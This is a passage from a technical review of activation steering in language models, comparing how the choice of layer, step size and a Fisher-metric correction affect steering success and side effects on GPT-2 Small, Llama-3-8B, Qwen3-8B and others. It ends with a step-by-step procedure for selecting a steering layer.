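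These counts combine all six competitors, so they don't isolate the benefit of replacing the flat metric. A case is counted only if both methods reach all four target probabilities, so the counts also depend on how many cases qualify. ActAdd reaches only 13 per cent of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so part of the rise on that model may come from having more cases to test. A shortage of cases is less likely to explain the results on the larger models. Wang and colleagues' comparison with the flat ablation has 93 cases at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, compared with 117 at layer 16, and about as many at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B as at layer 18.

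Ranking the layers by success rate gives a different order. CAA and ActAdd succeed more often at later layers in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, but not in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the choice of layer hardly affects the success rates of FishBack and the flat ablation.

The success rates also depend on how the step is set. In the first version of the preprint, FishBack used the step size that Wang and colleagues had tuned for flat steering, and it reached only 48 to 57 per cent of targets on GPT-2 Small. In the revision, which tunes the step size separately and fixes the step's component along *q*, it reaches 91 to 100 per cent. A low success rate at some layer may therefore mean only that the steps were too short.

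### Does a flatter metric explain the loss?

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss at depth to the metric being better conditioned there, which lowers the upper limit on the correction's gain. Their measurements don't support this well. On Llama-3-8B, the median condition number is about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, yet the number of significant comparisons falls from 10 to 1. On Qwen3-8B, the condition number does fall sharply between the middle and deepest layers, but the limit on the gain at layer 27 is still in the hundreds.

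They also note that the effective rank is in single digits at the deepest layers, so the correction has few directions to work in. But the effective rank is in single digits at every layer they measured on the two larger models, including layers where FishBack does well, and on Qwen3-8B it is highest at layer 27.

Their other evidence concerns the direction of *q*. For each case, they calculated *q*ᵀ*Gq*, which is larger when *q* points in directions the output is sensitive to, and a related alignment measure, the square root of *q*ᵀ*Gq* divided by the length of *Jq*. They correlated both measures with FishBack's gain over the flat ablation.

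| Model | Layer | Correlation of gain with *q*ᵀ*Gq* | Correlation of gain with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| | 6 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| | 9 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| | 11 | 0.07 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| | 16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| | 24 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| | 18 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| | 27 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

On the larger models, the correlations are close to zero at the early layers and strongest at the deepest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage at depth holds only on prompts where *q* still lies along sensitive directions. GPT-2 Small has only 13 to 28 cases per layer, and its one significant correlation, −0.41, has the opposite sign, which they do not explain.

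The correlations on the larger models are worth following up, but in theory the gain depends on how *q* is spread over the spectrum, which neither measure reflects. If *q* lay entirely along the most sensitive eigenvector, both measures would be high and the correction would gain nothing. A strong correlation at a layer with little overall advantage may mean that the correction helps on some prompts and hurts on others. If so, and if the pattern holds on new prompts, a researcher could use the alignment to decide when to apply the correction.

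FishBack's fixed component along *q* is a simpler explanation, because a perpendicular correction more than twice the solved size should do worse than flat steering. The correction is about 1.7, 2.0 and 2.5 times the solved size at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, and 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1 times at layers 6, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B. On GPT-2 Small, it never exceeds about 1.6 times the solved size.

This fits the collapse at both deepest layers and the lack of a collapse on GPT-2 Small. It doesn't fit the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, where the factor is 2.0 and all 18 comparisons are significant. Repeating the experiment at the deepest layers with the solved direction would show how much of the loss comes from overshooting.

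### Layer sweeps with ordinary steering vectors

Most layer sweeps measure how far a fixed vector moves the target behaviour. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) ran one on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, using prompts with a single correct next token, such as the country for a given capital. At each layer, the steering vector was the average activation on prompts with a chosen answer minus the average on the other prompts. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and recorded how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

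Intervening at late layers worked, but intervening at the middle layer, the conventional choice, had little or no effect. In a separate demonstration, Billa tried to steer the models' answers from London towards Paris. This worked at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 13 of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, but not at the middle layer of either model.

Billa proposes predicting the best layer for steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation. A layer's score is the share of prompts on which the correct answer then ranks first. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Its correlation with the steering effect across layers was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the type of question. The score and the steering effect both rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the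 pooled correlation from 0.78 to a still substantial 0.51.

The same study measured sensitivity to random steps of one per cent of the activation's length. This sensitivity had a pooled correlation of −0.71 with the steering effect, so the layers most sensitive to random steps tended to be the worst layers to steer. This is good evidence against choosing a layer by sensitivity alone. The strength of the correlation is less certain, because Billa divides the change in token scores by the length of the step. Layers with long activations therefore get low values, and if activations grow with depth, the measure will fall with depth for that reason alone. Repeating the analysis without the division would show how much this affects the correlation.

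Steering at late layers also produced more of the intended effect relative to its side effects. Billa divided the rise in the chosen answer's probability by the KL divergence that the same vector caused on 50 unrelated prompts. For completing sequences such as days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the recommended layer and 0.09 at the middle layer.

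Steering works better at late layers on these tasks because it only has to replace one next token with another. For behaviours that develop over a whole response, steering can work better at earlier layers. In Billa's test of refusal on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the middle layer already separated the two classes almost perfectly. The trained vectors in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* also worked less well in layers near the output.

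*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies cases where a model recovers from steering, also favours an earlier layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, the available sparse autoencoder came from layer 50, but steering at layer 33 gave clearer results. The suggested explanation is that an earlier edit leaves more layers to correct it. If so, layer 33 is useful for studying recovery but a poor choice when the aim is to prevent it. The preprint acknowledges that choosing a layer for its favourable results could introduce bias.

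### Narrowing the search

A full sweep tests every combination of layer and steering strength, so several 2026 preprints first rank layers by their recorded activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks them by d′, which measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread within each. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the three highest-ranked layers recovered a median of 97 per cent of the best gain in a sweep of 22 layers, with over 86 per cent fewer steered runs. The top-ranked layer alone recovered 83 per cent.

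*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures how closely the directions from different examples align. For each concept and layer, it computes 500 difference vectors from five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, then averages the cosine similarity between them. Steering at a suitable strength was more likely to work well at layers where this average was high.

*TopoSteer* (2026) also scores the arrangement of the difference vectors by the total length of the shortest network of links connecting them all. A few outliers can inflate this length, so the method also reports the longest link's share of the total. The method needs no trial steering, but its computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

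All three scores take much less compute than *G*, but they describe the recorded activations, not how a push affects the later layers. A researcher can use them to shortlist layers but still has to test those layers.

### Choosing a layer for each prompt

The best layer can also vary between prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and AI risk. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the log-odds of the answer that matched the target behaviour. The slope of this line is the question's steerability.

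Using the best layer for each question instead of one layer per behaviour raised CAA's average steerability by 55 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86 per cent on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer was on average 3.8 and 6.5 layers away from the fixed one, respectively. But finding it requires knowing which answer matches the behaviour, so these gains are an upper limit for a practical method.

Gadgil and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the best layer from a text embedding of the prompt. The table gives average steerability on new questions. The L2S method also computes a different steering vector for each prompt.

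| Model | Vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| | L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | CAA | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| | L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 |

Steering at the predicted layer improves steerability by 10 to 19 per cent. With CAA, this improvement is about a third of the possible gain on Llama and a seventh on Qwen. Switching from CAA to L2S at a fixed layer helps more than choosing the layer does, so a researcher with limited time should probably improve the vector first.

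Part of the variation between layers may come from the length of the push. Gadgil and colleagues use the same multipliers at every layer, but each layer has its own vector, and its length relative to the activations there can vary. Repeating the comparison with pushes of equal relative length would show how much of the benefit comes from the layer itself. Steerability also doesn't measure side effects, although the paper's separate ratings of fluency, repetition and coherence on open-ended answers stayed above 4.5 out of 5.

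*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to several layers at once. It finds that for most combinations of trait and model, no fixed set of layers works as well as choosing layers for each input. For some combinations, strong fixed rules even did worse than no steering. As in *Where to Steer*, the search for the best layers uses the correct answer, so the deployed system has to predict those layers without knowing the answer.

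### A selection procedure

The search can follow the two-stage sweep in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which chooses layers on a separate validation set. The first stage tries strengths of −1 and 1 at every layer to find the layer with the largest difference in behaviour. The second tests nine layers around that layer at eight strengths from −2 to 2, plus the unsteered model. In a 32-layer model, this takes about 120 settings instead of nearly 260 for a full grid. The following procedure combines this sweep with the checks on scale and side effects.

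1. Decide what counts as success, including the target concept probability, the measure of side effects and whether to judge one token or a whole response. Set aside prompts for the final test.
2. Record the typical activation length at each layer, and express every step as a fraction of it.
3. Run a coarse sweep over all layers in both directions. If that is too expensive, draw up a shortlist with d′ or the agreement between difference vectors, and add at least one early and one late layer.
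4. At the three or so best layers, sweep the strength and find where each prompt reaches the target probability. Record the side effects there and the share of prompts that reach it.
5. Compare side effects between layers on the prompts that reach the target at all of them. Report the failures separately.
6. Compute *G* at the remaining layers and compare the corrected step with the flat one. Keep the correction only if it reduces side effects at the same concept probability.
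7. Test the chosen layer, vector and strength on the prompts set aside in step 1, including the text that follows the steered token if the application generates more than one.

If steering has no effect at any layer, the problem is more likely the vector or the method than the layer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), steering at three layers per model changed answers in four model families, but Gemma-4 stayed at its unsteered baseline at every layer and strength tested. Testing only three layers could still have missed a narrow range of layers where steering works.

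An isolated peak in the response is another warning sign, because it may not recur on new prompts. When the same study reused its vectors on a different set of questions, OLMo-2 responded strongly at layer 16 with a strength of 0.5, but its response did not vary smoothly around that setting. A layer that works over a range of strengths is a safer choice.

An average can hide prompts that steering moves in the wrong direction. When Gadgil and colleagues tested CAA at a fixed layer on Llama-2-7B-Chat, about a quarter of the questions had zero or negative steerability. If many prompts respond like this, the researcher should try choosing the layer for each prompt or leaving those prompts unsteered.

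A low side-effect ratio is misleading when few prompts reach the target, as with the flat ablation on Qwen3-8B. If the probe's score rises but the probabilities of the concept's tokens don't, the problem may be the probe, and changing the layer may not help.
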